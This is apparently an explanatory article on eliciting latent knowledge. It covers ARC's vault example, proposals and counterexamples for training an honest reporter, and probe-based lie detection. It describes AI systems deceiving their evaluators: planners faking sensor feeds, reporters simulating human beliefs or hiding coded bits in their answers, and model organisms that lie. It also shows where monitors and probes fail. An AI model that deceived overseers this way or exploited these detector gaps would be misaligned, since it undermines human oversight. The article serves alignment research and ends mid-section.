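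The same ambiguity can arise in training language models. In Astral Codex Ten's example, developers want a model to stop saying that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They mark that answer wrong and "nothing happens" right, and they grade answers to many other questions the same way. Their marks fit the rules "tell the truth" and "say what the questioner thinks is true" equally well.

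If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss than the direct translator. Suppose the labellers are fooled in 3 of 10,000 cases and each answer they reject adds 1 to the total loss. The direct translator then has an average loss of 0.0003, while the human simulator copies the mistakes and has a loss of zero. Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). If a model can learn the pattern behind the evaluator's mistakes, then under the paper's assumptions every model that performs optimally in training is dishonest. Random mistakes do less harm, because a model that cannot predict them may still do best by answering honestly.

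Friedl and colleagues' main theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor any one of the models that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels and later has to assess code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

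The theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it does not show that the human simulator is the likely result. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that a network would answer by translating what it had already worked out. Even when two solutions have equal loss, training may favour one for other reasons, such as simplicity. Most attempts to solve ELK try to find or create such a preference for the direct translator.

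### Ten faked plans in 10,000

Failures that are very rare among possible plans can still be common among the plans the AI chooses. Suppose the planner considers 10,000 plans. Ten of them fake the camera feed and let a thief take the diamond, and the other 9,990 leave the feed alone. The predictor gives each of the 9,990 a 0.95 probability of producing a good-looking video, because a thief sometimes gets through and the camera shows the theft. It gives each of the ten a probability of 1, because the fake picture looks good whatever happens to the diamond.

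The planner picks the plan with the highest score, so it always picks one of the ten faked plans, which a random choice would do only once in 1,000 times. Before approving the plan, the owner asks the reporter whether the diamond will still be in the vault. The human simulator predicts that a person watching the forecast video would see a diamond, so it answers yes. The owner approves the plan and loses the diamond. The direct translator would answer no for all ten faked plans, so the planner would have to use an honest one, and the diamond would have a 95% chance of staying in the vault.

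More searching makes the problem worse. If each plan independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of faking the feed, a planner that considers 100 plans has about a 10% chance of finding at least one that does. The chance rises to 63% at 1,000 plans and 99.995% at 10,000. A better planner is therefore more likely to deceive its owner, even though no part of the system has deception as a goal.

A reporter that is usually honest may not be enough either. Suppose it catches each faked plan with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then catches all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The other 65% of the time, at least one faked plan survives and the planner picks a fake. Raising the catch rate to 99% cuts that to about 10%. The ten plans might share a trick, and then the reporter would tend to catch all of them or none. False alarms matter much less, because a reporter that wrongly rejected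 half of the honest plans would still leave 4,995 equally good ones to choose from.

### The worst case, for questions with clear answers

ARC judges proposals through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. If the builder can't show that the breaker's story is inconsistent or that training would avoid the bad reporter, the proposal fails, even if the breaker hasn't shown that the case is likely.

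This is an unusually strict standard. No real network reasons purely with a Bayes net, for example. Christiano and colleagues reply that a predictor could use one for at least some of its reasoning, and that it would be odd for a method to work on messy real networks and fail on such a simple one. They mainly worry that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. They also find the strict version quicker to work on, because they can test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment would take. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

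The standard also requires the model with a reporter to run about as fast as the original, perform about as well at its main task, and take a similar amount of computation to train. ARC worries that otherwise some developers would use the more efficient system without the reporter.

A hypothetical counterexample shows that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that the method will fail on the models people build. The ELK report acknowledges that the simple approach might work in practice, or that people might manage with weaker AI systems until those systems helped solve the problem. A worst-case standard is easier to justify for auditing, because an adversarial model would look for cases where the auditor's method fails.

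ARC is much less demanding about which questions a proposal must handle. It requires good answers only where someone who understood what had happened would find the answer clear, which it calls *narrow* elicitation. To defeat a proposal, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. Asking whether the diamond is still there is a fair test if a thief has stolen it and left a fake, but not if someone has replaced its carbon atoms one by one over many years, because people could disagree about whether it is still the same diamond.

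The question can have a clear answer even if the predictor's concepts are quite unlike a person's. Suppose an AI describes the world as changing physical fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. If nobody has touched it, the reporter should say yes, even though the AI has no concept of a lasting object. If someone secretly replaced it with a matching chair, "yes" would be plainly wrong. The chair looks the same in both cases, but for different reasons. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC later proposed testing for this difference directly by checking whether the diamond appears safe for the normal reason.

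Defining what it means for a model to "know" something is harder, and the ELK report offers only informal signs of knowledge. One is that some feature of the predictor's computation tracks where the diamond is and improves the predictor's forecasts. Friedl and colleagues formally define an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable given its beliefs and observations. By this definition, a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and wrongly calls a player offside is honest but not truthful. The definition assumes that the model and its developers describe the world using the same variables, so it leaves out the translation problem that ARC considers central.

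Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough to use powerful AI safely. If people can confirm that they are alive, healthy and free to think, they can leave harder questions about the future to their wiser selves. But narrow elicitation would miss some of what an auditor would want to know. In one of their examples, a marketer designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer to devote himself to making paperclips five years later. The viewer never sees anything wrong, and the reporter's answers might leave out the advertisement's influence because it works in a way people do not understand. ARC hopes to deal with such manipulation by other means.

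### How auditing relates to ELK

Computer scientists often compare how hard problems are by *reduction*. If solving problem A would let someone solve problem B, then A is at least as hard as B.

Suppose someone builds an auditing tool that can expose what any model knows, even if the model tries to prevent it. The vault's owner can run the predictor on a proposed plan, give the tool the predictor's weights and activations, and ask whether the diamond will still be there. The predictor does not resist, so this should be easier than auditing a model that does. The tool gives the answer a direct translator would give. Building the tool is therefore at least as hard as solving ELK for clear questions like this one.

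This works only if the tool reports facts. A detector that outputs only "deceptive" or "not deceptive" could correctly find nothing deceptive in the predictor even though the diamond was gone. To meet ARC's standard, the tool must also be efficient. The planner may need answers about 10,000 plans, so a tool that took a team of experts a month per question would not qualify, though it might suit an auditor. Slow, labor-intensive auditing could therefore be possible even if the efficient reporter ARC wants is not. For the strict version of ELK, the tool would also have to work on every predictor that training might produce, not only on today's models.

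Christiano and colleagues also regard interpretability and training an honest reporter as extremely closely related approaches. In the simplest case, researchers might find a neuron that represents whether the diamond is in the room and read the answer from it. They would have to check that it did not represent whether a *person would think* the diamond is in the room, which they could probably do by studying its connections to other neurons. But if the translation from the predictor's internal states into human terms is more complicated than the predictor itself, a tool can easily show the structure researchers hope to find even when it isn't there. Researchers then need rules for choosing between correct and spurious readings, and such rules could also be used to train an honest reporter.

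Conversely, solving ELK would not be enough to audit a model, because an audit must also determine what the model aims at. ARC chose questions about the outside world, such as where the diamond is, to avoid having to decide what the AI was trying to do. An honest reporter could warn that a plan loses the diamond without revealing whether the planner had stumbled on a loophole or was helping the thief on purpose. It might also help with some questions about aims. For example, whether a model will copy itself to another computer next month is a question of fact, and a model that can predict its own behaviour may contain the answer. But a model may lack an accurate representation of its own aims, in which case even an honest reporter could not reveal them.

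One way around this is to build a system without aims of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes such a system, a predictor that writes out explanations for people to inspect. The paper concedes that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so ELK is "not fully resolved", but argues that its safety guarantees do not require a full solution. This approach would not help an auditor who has to examine a model that does have aims.

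The reverse reduction also fails because the predictor in the vault is not scheming. It has no goal that depends on what the reporter says, and the human simulator misleads the owner only because training happened to produce it. A scheming model, however, could work against the auditor's tools. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* ranks detecting such a model's deception three levels above a potential solution to ELK.

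In its general form, ELK covers scheming models, since ARC wanted a method that works regardless of how the trained model operates internally. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered models that plan and optimise internally, but postponed most of that work until they could handle the simpler predictor. They hoped that a solution would carry over to deceptive models, since in both cases training has to select an honest model over a dishonest one with the same loss. They were unsure how much of the problem this would solve, and wrote that the simpler case might be 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty or only 5%.

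## Attempts to train an honest reporter, 2021 to 2026

In the vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator get the same score in training. To get the direct translator, developers need either training cases on which the two give different answers or another way to make training favour honesty. Christiano and colleagues tried both, alternating between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who describes a world in which each proposal fails. Training on easy cases failed because it could still produce the human simulator, so the builder next looked for better labels.

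### Labellers who know more

A reporter can easily simulate a person who only watches the video, so the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and label the cases afterwards. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and believes the video. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

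The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels whenever the direct translator does, but it fails later, when the AI finds an attack no person could have thought of, perhaps one that corrupts the camera's memory through an unknown property of transistors.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It trains an honest persona into a model and tries to stop that persona from merely predicting what an outside reviewer would say. A second model, which helps produce the training data, sees both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and knows which response came from which. A reviewer would see only the response, so this extra information rules out the simplest simulator. But the researchers arranged the extra facts themselves, while the breaker's reply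 concerns facts that no labeller knows.

The builder next gives the labellers AI assistants that run experiments and explain the results. The breaker grants that the assistants are honest, but objects that training a network may take much less computation than any process that gives humans the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does, and which might take far more computation to train. ARC allows only a little extra computation, so the labellers could reach the limit before they understood everything the predictor had learned. The reporter would then simulate the best-informed labeller possible within that limit.

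A more speculative method, imitative generalisation, leaves out the explanations. It searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and people then adopt that change. The new picture might contain no diamonds or robbers, so its users could forecast the video very well without knowing how to say where the diamond was. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch and compares it to receiving the program that runs our universe from the aliens who wrote it. Once someone found the part of the program that corresponds to people and chairs, the match might be obvious. ARC wanted a procedure for recognising the right match in any such program, but did not have one.

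### Penalties on the reporter

If better labels cannot separate the two reporters, developers can add a penalty R to the training loss L and choose the reporter r that minimises

L(r) + λR(r)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels both reporters have L = 0, so training should produce whichever has the smaller R.

*Complexity* is one candidate for R. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to encode how the predictor represents each thing people ask about. But the translator's size depends on the predictor. Suppose the model of human reasoning takes 10,000 lines of code, and the translator needs one line for each part of the predictor it uses. The translator is ten times shorter than the simulator if it uses 1,000 parts, but 100 times longer if it uses a million, in which case the penalty favours the simulator.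 A translator might need that many parts if the predictor represented a room as atoms or fields and someone asked how many people were in it. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is unrealistic, but they think translation could already be quite complicated for existing networks.

*Computation time* looks better, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has done, while the simulator has to reason afresh from the video. But a translator might have to consult a large share of a predictor with ten trillion parts, whereas the simulator has little work to do as long as the training questions are easy for a person to reason about. Harder questions don't necessarily help, since one that depended on an encrypted message could be too hard for both reporters. ARC found this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones. It could not rule out a set of questions on which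 the honest reporter would be faster, and it left finding one as an open problem.

A third penalty discourages the reporter from relying on what people will see. The predictor works out what happens in the vault before it works out what the camera shows, so the builder penalizes the reporter according to how much computation the predictor needed to produce whatever the reporter reads. Suppose a thief leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after he has gone. The translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out the rip, because the rip determines what the owner will believe.

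The breaker imagines a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond and will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected. The owner is then certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but the thief may still steal it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that the owner will think so. In this case it stops early and outputs "safe".

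The builder can also penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator produces gibberish with any predictor except the one it was made for, while a simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. The breaker responds with a reporter that carries a description of the intended predictor. If it finds a match, it simulates a person, and otherwise it answers nonsense. This adds little to the reporter when the predictor is easy to describe. A predictor can be easy to describe and still hard to translate, as with the Game of Life, which has a few short rules but a potentially enormous number of cells.

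### Consistency across questions

People might also catch a simulator by comparing its answers across many cases. In ARC's example, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief. Some of the AI's plans include a harmless-looking pattern of memory access, and 49% of those plans end in a faked video. The predictor's estimates reflect this, but people think 1% of those plans end that way.

When the pattern occurs, the diamond appears safe about half the time. The human simulator explains those cases as a person would, treating tampering and real safety as equally likely. It therefore reports tampering about 25% of the time, safety about 25% of the time, and both less than 1% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time, safety 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, which is consistent with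 independence. People could penalise the odd correlation in the simulator's answers without knowing what the memory access does.

The breaker next proposes a reporter that adjusts its answers to pass the check by making the correlations look natural. It needs to identify where people's beliefs are wrong. That seems to take many runs of the huge predictor, but a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal enough of those errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues call this reply "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

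By the end of the exercise, they doubted there was one fundamental obstacle. Several of their techniques dealt with the simplest human simulator, and the remaining problems might be a series of technical difficulties. Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### The 2022 prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to outsiders in January 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. An entry could win without solving ELK, as long as it forced the breaker to assume something new about the world.

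The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest, it had received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI. ARC names 16 people or teams under this heading and 13 under the other five combined. The direct translator's answers carry more of the predictor's knowledge, because the human simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or a thief has faked the video perfectly. The builder has a second AI guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and rewards the reporter when the guesses are good. In one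 winning version, the predictor must make its forecasts from the reporter's output, so anything the reporter leaves out makes the forecasts worse. Natural language autoencoders, a later tool, similarly score a description of an activation by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

A reporter can pass this test dishonestly by hiding a code in its answers. Each time it chooses between "the diamond is there" and "there is a diamond", it sends one bit, so 1,000 answers can carry 1,000 bits. Developers can stop this by allowing only "yes" and "no" and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. The breaker can then propose a reporter that picks one complete story from the many that fit the video and uses that choice as the code. Almost anything could be happening on the far side of the moon, so a claim about it could stand for an unrelated fact in the predictor.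 Banning questions about the moon would not be enough, because wherever tampering is possible, the video leaves some relevant facts open, including whether anyone tampered. ARC considered it a substantial extra assumption that such a code would work, so it gave these proposals prizes.

The other winning families met similar replies.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | A world in which it fails |
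|---|---|---|
| Penalise answers that change abruptly | A thief puts up a screen slightly faster on each attempt. The simulator's answer flips once the camera misses it, though the theft is nearly the same | The predictor stores facts as sentences, so a tiny change such as adding "not" reverses the truth |
| Let the reporter read only a few activations | The simulator needs the whole video, while the translator needs only a few facts | Facts have no fixed location, so the reporter must choose where to look, and it may discover what people will believe before it discovers the truth |
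| Compress the predictor's state to remove the video | The simulator has nothing to work from | The compressor simulates the person and passes on the conclusions |
| Change the predictor's state until the reporter's answer changes, then check its other answers | Changing a real fact should have sensible consequences | The reporter detects the change and reads it as an instruction about which story to tell |
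| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A small update should preserve honesty more easily than it switches to simulation | The predictor develops a second way of forecasting, and a simulator is easier to add for it than a translator |

The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC. Several contained ideas that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This is some evidence that ARC had not overlooked an easy answer, but it is not strong because the entrants started from the same list of proposals and counterexamples.

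### Many readings of one network

In November 2022 a post on the Alignment Forum raised a problem from logic. Even if developers could guarantee that the reporter only translates and never deliberately misreports, training would still select for an *interpretation*, an assignment of words to things in the predictor, that makes the teacher's answers true. Many interpretations may do this. For example, one number in the predictor might track whether a diamond is on the pedestal, and another might track whether something on the pedestal sparkles. If the two agree in every training case, "diamond" could refer to either.

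More cases would separate those two readings, but they would not necessarily stop a reporter that makes up a new dictionary for each question. Such a reporter could work out what the teacher would say, then search the predictor for a way to interpret the words that makes that answer true. The argument for this possibility draws on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has an interpretation that makes them all true. The theorem does not guarantee that a particular finite network contains such an interpretation, but a larger network has more candidate interpretations.

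The author concludes that ELK turns into one of two other projects. If developers want the truth about the vault even where the predictor is mistaken, they need automated science. If they want to know what the predictor believes, they need automated mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining a network's calculations part by part. The author prefers the second. A reporter would learn from experts' readings of small parts of the predictor and work up to larger ones. The experts would start while the predictor was still simple and record where each concept first appeared. The author compares this to how names work, since "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846.

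This proposal replaces ordinary labellers with experts, so the reporter could learn to simulate the experts instead. The author accepts that such a reporter would copy the experts' systematic errors. But to predict what an expert would say about part of a network, the reporter has to examine that part, which the original human simulator never does.

### A formal version of the problem

Friedl and colleagues defined ELK mathematically in June 2026, using *causal influence diagrams*, which are graphs of facts, decisions and scores with arrows that show what affects what. In one example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Arrows run from sunshine to the measurements, from the measurements to the AI's answer, and from the answer to its score. No arrow runs directly from sunshine to the score, because the developers never observe sunshine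 and cannot check answers about it.

A *robustly capable* agent adopts the highest-scoring policy however the environment changes. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows zero, but the developers check answers against another weather station. The agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from its other information. Its honest answer about a fact Y is the value it considers most probable, which is the y that maximises P(Y = y | o), where o is what the agent observes and P comes from its own model of the world.

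The paper shows that if the observations are enough to determine Y, a sufficiently capable agent is honest exactly when it is truthful. Developers who can check the truth can then reward honesty without reading the agent's beliefs.

The impossibility theorem shows that training may produce a simulator of the evaluator. It compares two scores, U for true answers and U′ for answers the evaluator would accept. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same policies are best under both scores. A training method that could return any agent with the best score could therefore return one that pursues U′.

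The premise, which Friedl and colleagues call indifference between robustly capable agents, already contains most of that conclusion. The penalties of 2021 were attempts to make training *not* indifferent. The theorem leaves open whether a method that favours faster reporters or reads the network's internals could succeed, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. The theorem also sets aside the ontology mismatch that made imitative generalisation fail. It makes the 2021 argument about equal scores precise but doesn't change the verdict on ARC's proposals.

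### Training across levels of oversight

Developers could also tell the model how good its evaluators are. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attached a description of the evaluator to each training example. At test time, they described a better evaluator than any in the training data, hoping the model would use what it already knew about good evaluation.

In the first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on political writing, with each piece labelled as one of four slants from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then tested it on 1,350 new pairs of prompts with the label "UNBIASED". The model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. It had scored 82.0% before any of this training, so the labels prevented a little under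 half of the drop. Closely related Claude models wrote the training texts and graded the results, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as evidence only of the direction of the effect, not its size.

The second experiment was about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether a user's one-digit addition was correct. If the sum was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and a label gave its value. In the test, the label described an evaluator who gave no credit for false agreement. The model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% after training with shuffled labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs. The model learned to use the label in six of them and remained sycophantic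 in the other three.

The second result is weaker evidence about ELK than it may seem. Whenever s was below 1, the evaluator rewarded the truth more than agreement, so the model had already been graded honestly on this task and only had to continue a trend. But in the hard cases of ELK, no evaluator in training knows the answer.

The Alignment Research Center considered this kind of extrapolation in 2022. Suppose developers train a model on judgements from increasingly careful judges, H(1) to H(N), and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. It might instead learn to imitate H(M), a judge more careful than any in the data who still misses some tampering. Labelling each judgement with its judge's number makes it harder for the model to settle on one judge, since it has to reproduce the mistakes of each. But the model may then learn how the data arose for each number, and it could behave badly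 when given a number that was not in the data. The 2026 experiments do not answer this objection, because people can check one-digit sums and recognise slanted articles. The experiments usefully show that labels can change how a model generalises, but they do not alter the 2021 verdict.

### How much the counterexamples matter in practice

Some of ARC's counterexamples matter more because they describe worlds that resemble the real one. A language model learns from human writing, so it already has a good model of what people believe. Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could reuse that model, so simulating people's beliefs would take little computation. Other counterexamples need more special conditions. For example, a reporter that encodes the predictor's state in claims about the moon would need a code that took little computation to use and that the second AI could learn.

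Labelling errors could cause trouble even if the penalties work. If training needs 10,000 examples to produce an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 may be harmless. If it needs a billion, the labellers can make almost no errors. ARC suggests penalising only clearly wrong answers, training an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour. Developers could use all three without a worst-case solution, and ARC expected the best practical attempt at ELK to draw on many of its imperfect proposals.

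Training might produce a reporter that is part translator and part simulator. In discussing compression, the Alignment Research Center expected that the best compressor would in practice translate in some places and imitate people in others. A reporter that did the same could answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly and still report what people would believe whenever someone tampered with a camera. To detect this, developers would have to test it on tampering that they knew about but the labellers had missed.

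## Probes for what a model believes, 2022 to 2026

A reporter trained on people's answers may learn to simulate those people. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this by training a probe without any answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in a model's activations that satisfies a rule of logic: exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

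### Looking for truth without labels

CCS starts from yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from each, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers run both through the model and record the activations. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

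(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always outputting 0.5, so the other term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the cats question and "No" a probability of 0.2. The loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Answering 0.5 to both would give a loss of 0.25. Answering 1 and 0 would give a loss of zero, but so would answering 0 and 1, which means that cats are not mammals. A probe for falsehood can therefore have the same loss as a probe for truth, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe with its answers as given and with them reversed, and kept the better result.

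Averaged across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. In a test that matters more for auditing, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions to encourage the models to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS stayed accurate on the same model, with 82.1% before and 83.8% after, so the model's activations still contained answers that its output no longer gave.

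### Why consistency does not single out truth

Many things besides truth obey the two rules. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no property of the questions can give a CCS loss of zero. Take the property of having an even number of letters. The probe answers 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question has it, and the reverse when it does not. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are cats birds?" has 12, so the probe says yes to both, with a loss of zero each time. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that for any CCS probe, even an imperfect one, there is another with the same loss that gives any set of answers one likes. (This proof uses a slightly corrected version of the loss.)

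The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a simple linear probe could express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With these words added, CCS and two simpler methods did no better than chance at judging the reviews. Many of the CCS probes detected which word the prompt contained with 100% accuracy.

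A more realistic version added a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then said, again at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. In another experiment, the prompt described only Alice's general attitude, without giving her verdict on the example. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the examples her attitude affected. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting values.

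Training a probe without labels did not solve the human simulator problem, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

### Models that err on cue

To measure how well a probe recovers the truth, researchers must know both the truth and when the model departs from it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, met both conditions by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. He calls 45 + 32 = 87 true and 45 + 32 = 77 false. They trained eight base models of up to 12 billion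 parameters on each of 12 such tasks separately, producing 96 quirky models.

The most important test trained a probe on easy questions with Alice's name and then applied it to hard questions with Bob's. On the training questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the probe could learn to track either. The test used AUROC to measure which it had learned. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

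The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in training. CCS recovered 54%, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, which is its intended use. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while some on later layers instead followed what the model was about to say. In a separate test, Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to easy Alice questions alone, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

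The design copies two features of ELK: people can label only the easy cases, and the model's output is wrong in some of the others. But the quirky models learned to give the correct answers whenever they saw Alice's name, so a probe could score well by tracking what Alice would say. Farquhar and colleagues had already found probes doing something similar. The questions also use ordinary human concepts, so the design does not test translation from the model's concepts to human ones, which ARC considered the core of the problem.

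### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes four datasets, one of which is closer to the vault example. Each example in that dataset is a short Python program that puts a "Diamond" object in a list. A protector and a robber then each take a few actions, and the program makes three measurements: the highest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In some programs the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other lines make the shine always read 5 and the description always mention a diamond. All three measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone.

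A small model learns to predict the measurements, including the false ones, much as the predictor in the ELK report learns to predict the camera video. The researchers then try to turn it into a classifier that detects whether the diamond is there. They have 5,000 programs that they know contain no tampering and 20,000 for which they have only the measurements. In a tenth of these 20,000, all three measurements falsely indicate that the diamond is there.

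One technique uses failed tampering to train a probe. When two measurements indicate that the diamond is there and the third indicates that it is not, something has probably interfered. The researchers train the probe to separate such cases from trusted ones, then use it on programs where all three measurements are positive. This technique and three others clearly beat simple baselines on the vault programs. Roger and colleagues describe the four techniques' performance inconsistently, in one place as close to that of a classifier trained on the true answers and in another as well short of it.

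The other datasets were harder. One contains stories, written by GPT-4, about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may fake its bank records. A classifier trained on the true answers was almost perfect on this dataset, but the best technique that didn't use them did much worse. The most realistic dataset contains incorrect code that passes its tests, and there no technique closed much of the gap with a classifier trained on the true answers.

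This is the closest of these experiments to ELK, because nobody tells the model the truth about the hard cases during training. However, it does not include an AI that plans the tampering; the researchers wrote it themselves from 105 templates. An AI that searched for good measurements might find tricks unlike any of these, and might seldom leave the half-finished attempts that the most successful technique relies on. Roger and colleagues call the vault their least realistic dataset and warn that methods may succeed on it by using patterns that real tampering would not share.

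### Catching lies at a fixed rate of false alarms

Most work since 2025 has focused on detecting whether a model is lying, rather than whether a statement is true. That year, researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained linear probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how they then tested the probes in situations where models deceived without being instructed to, for example about insider trading.

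Anyone using such a probe has to choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Apollo chose a threshold that only 1% of ordinary answers should exceed, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at AISI and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. If 100 answers in 100,000 are lies, a probe with that catch rate and a 1% false alarm rate finds about 73 of them and raises about 999 false alarms.

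A high AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. The deceptive agent was Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of Gemini's actions. This method can work when deception is recognisable from the record, but it gives no access to what Gemini knew and left out.

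### New kinds of lie

Probes often miss lies that differ from those in their training data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a detector on two Llama models, but these figures combine lies the models were instructed to tell with lies they told unprompted. The detector separated the instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly. At the threshold used, however, it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger model's. The paper does not treat this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle, but an auditor would most need help with subtle lies.

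The Liars' Bench tests cover more kinds of lying. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), they include a model that tries to convince the user of something false about itself, a model that denies knowing the user's gender, and a model that gives wrong answers about biology or cybersecurity when the user seems to want the information for a weapon. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors performed close to chance in many of these settings.

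They wanted to know whether such failures came from the models' greater capability or from how the models had learned to lie. When prompts told models to lie, all four detectors they tried did better on more capable models, across 31 models from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, so capability was not the problem in that setting.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 *model organisms*, which are models with a planted flaw. One kind believes that the user is a woman but, when asked directly, says it has no information about their gender. It still uses the feminine form "allée" when the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery". The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through. Guessing gives 0.50.

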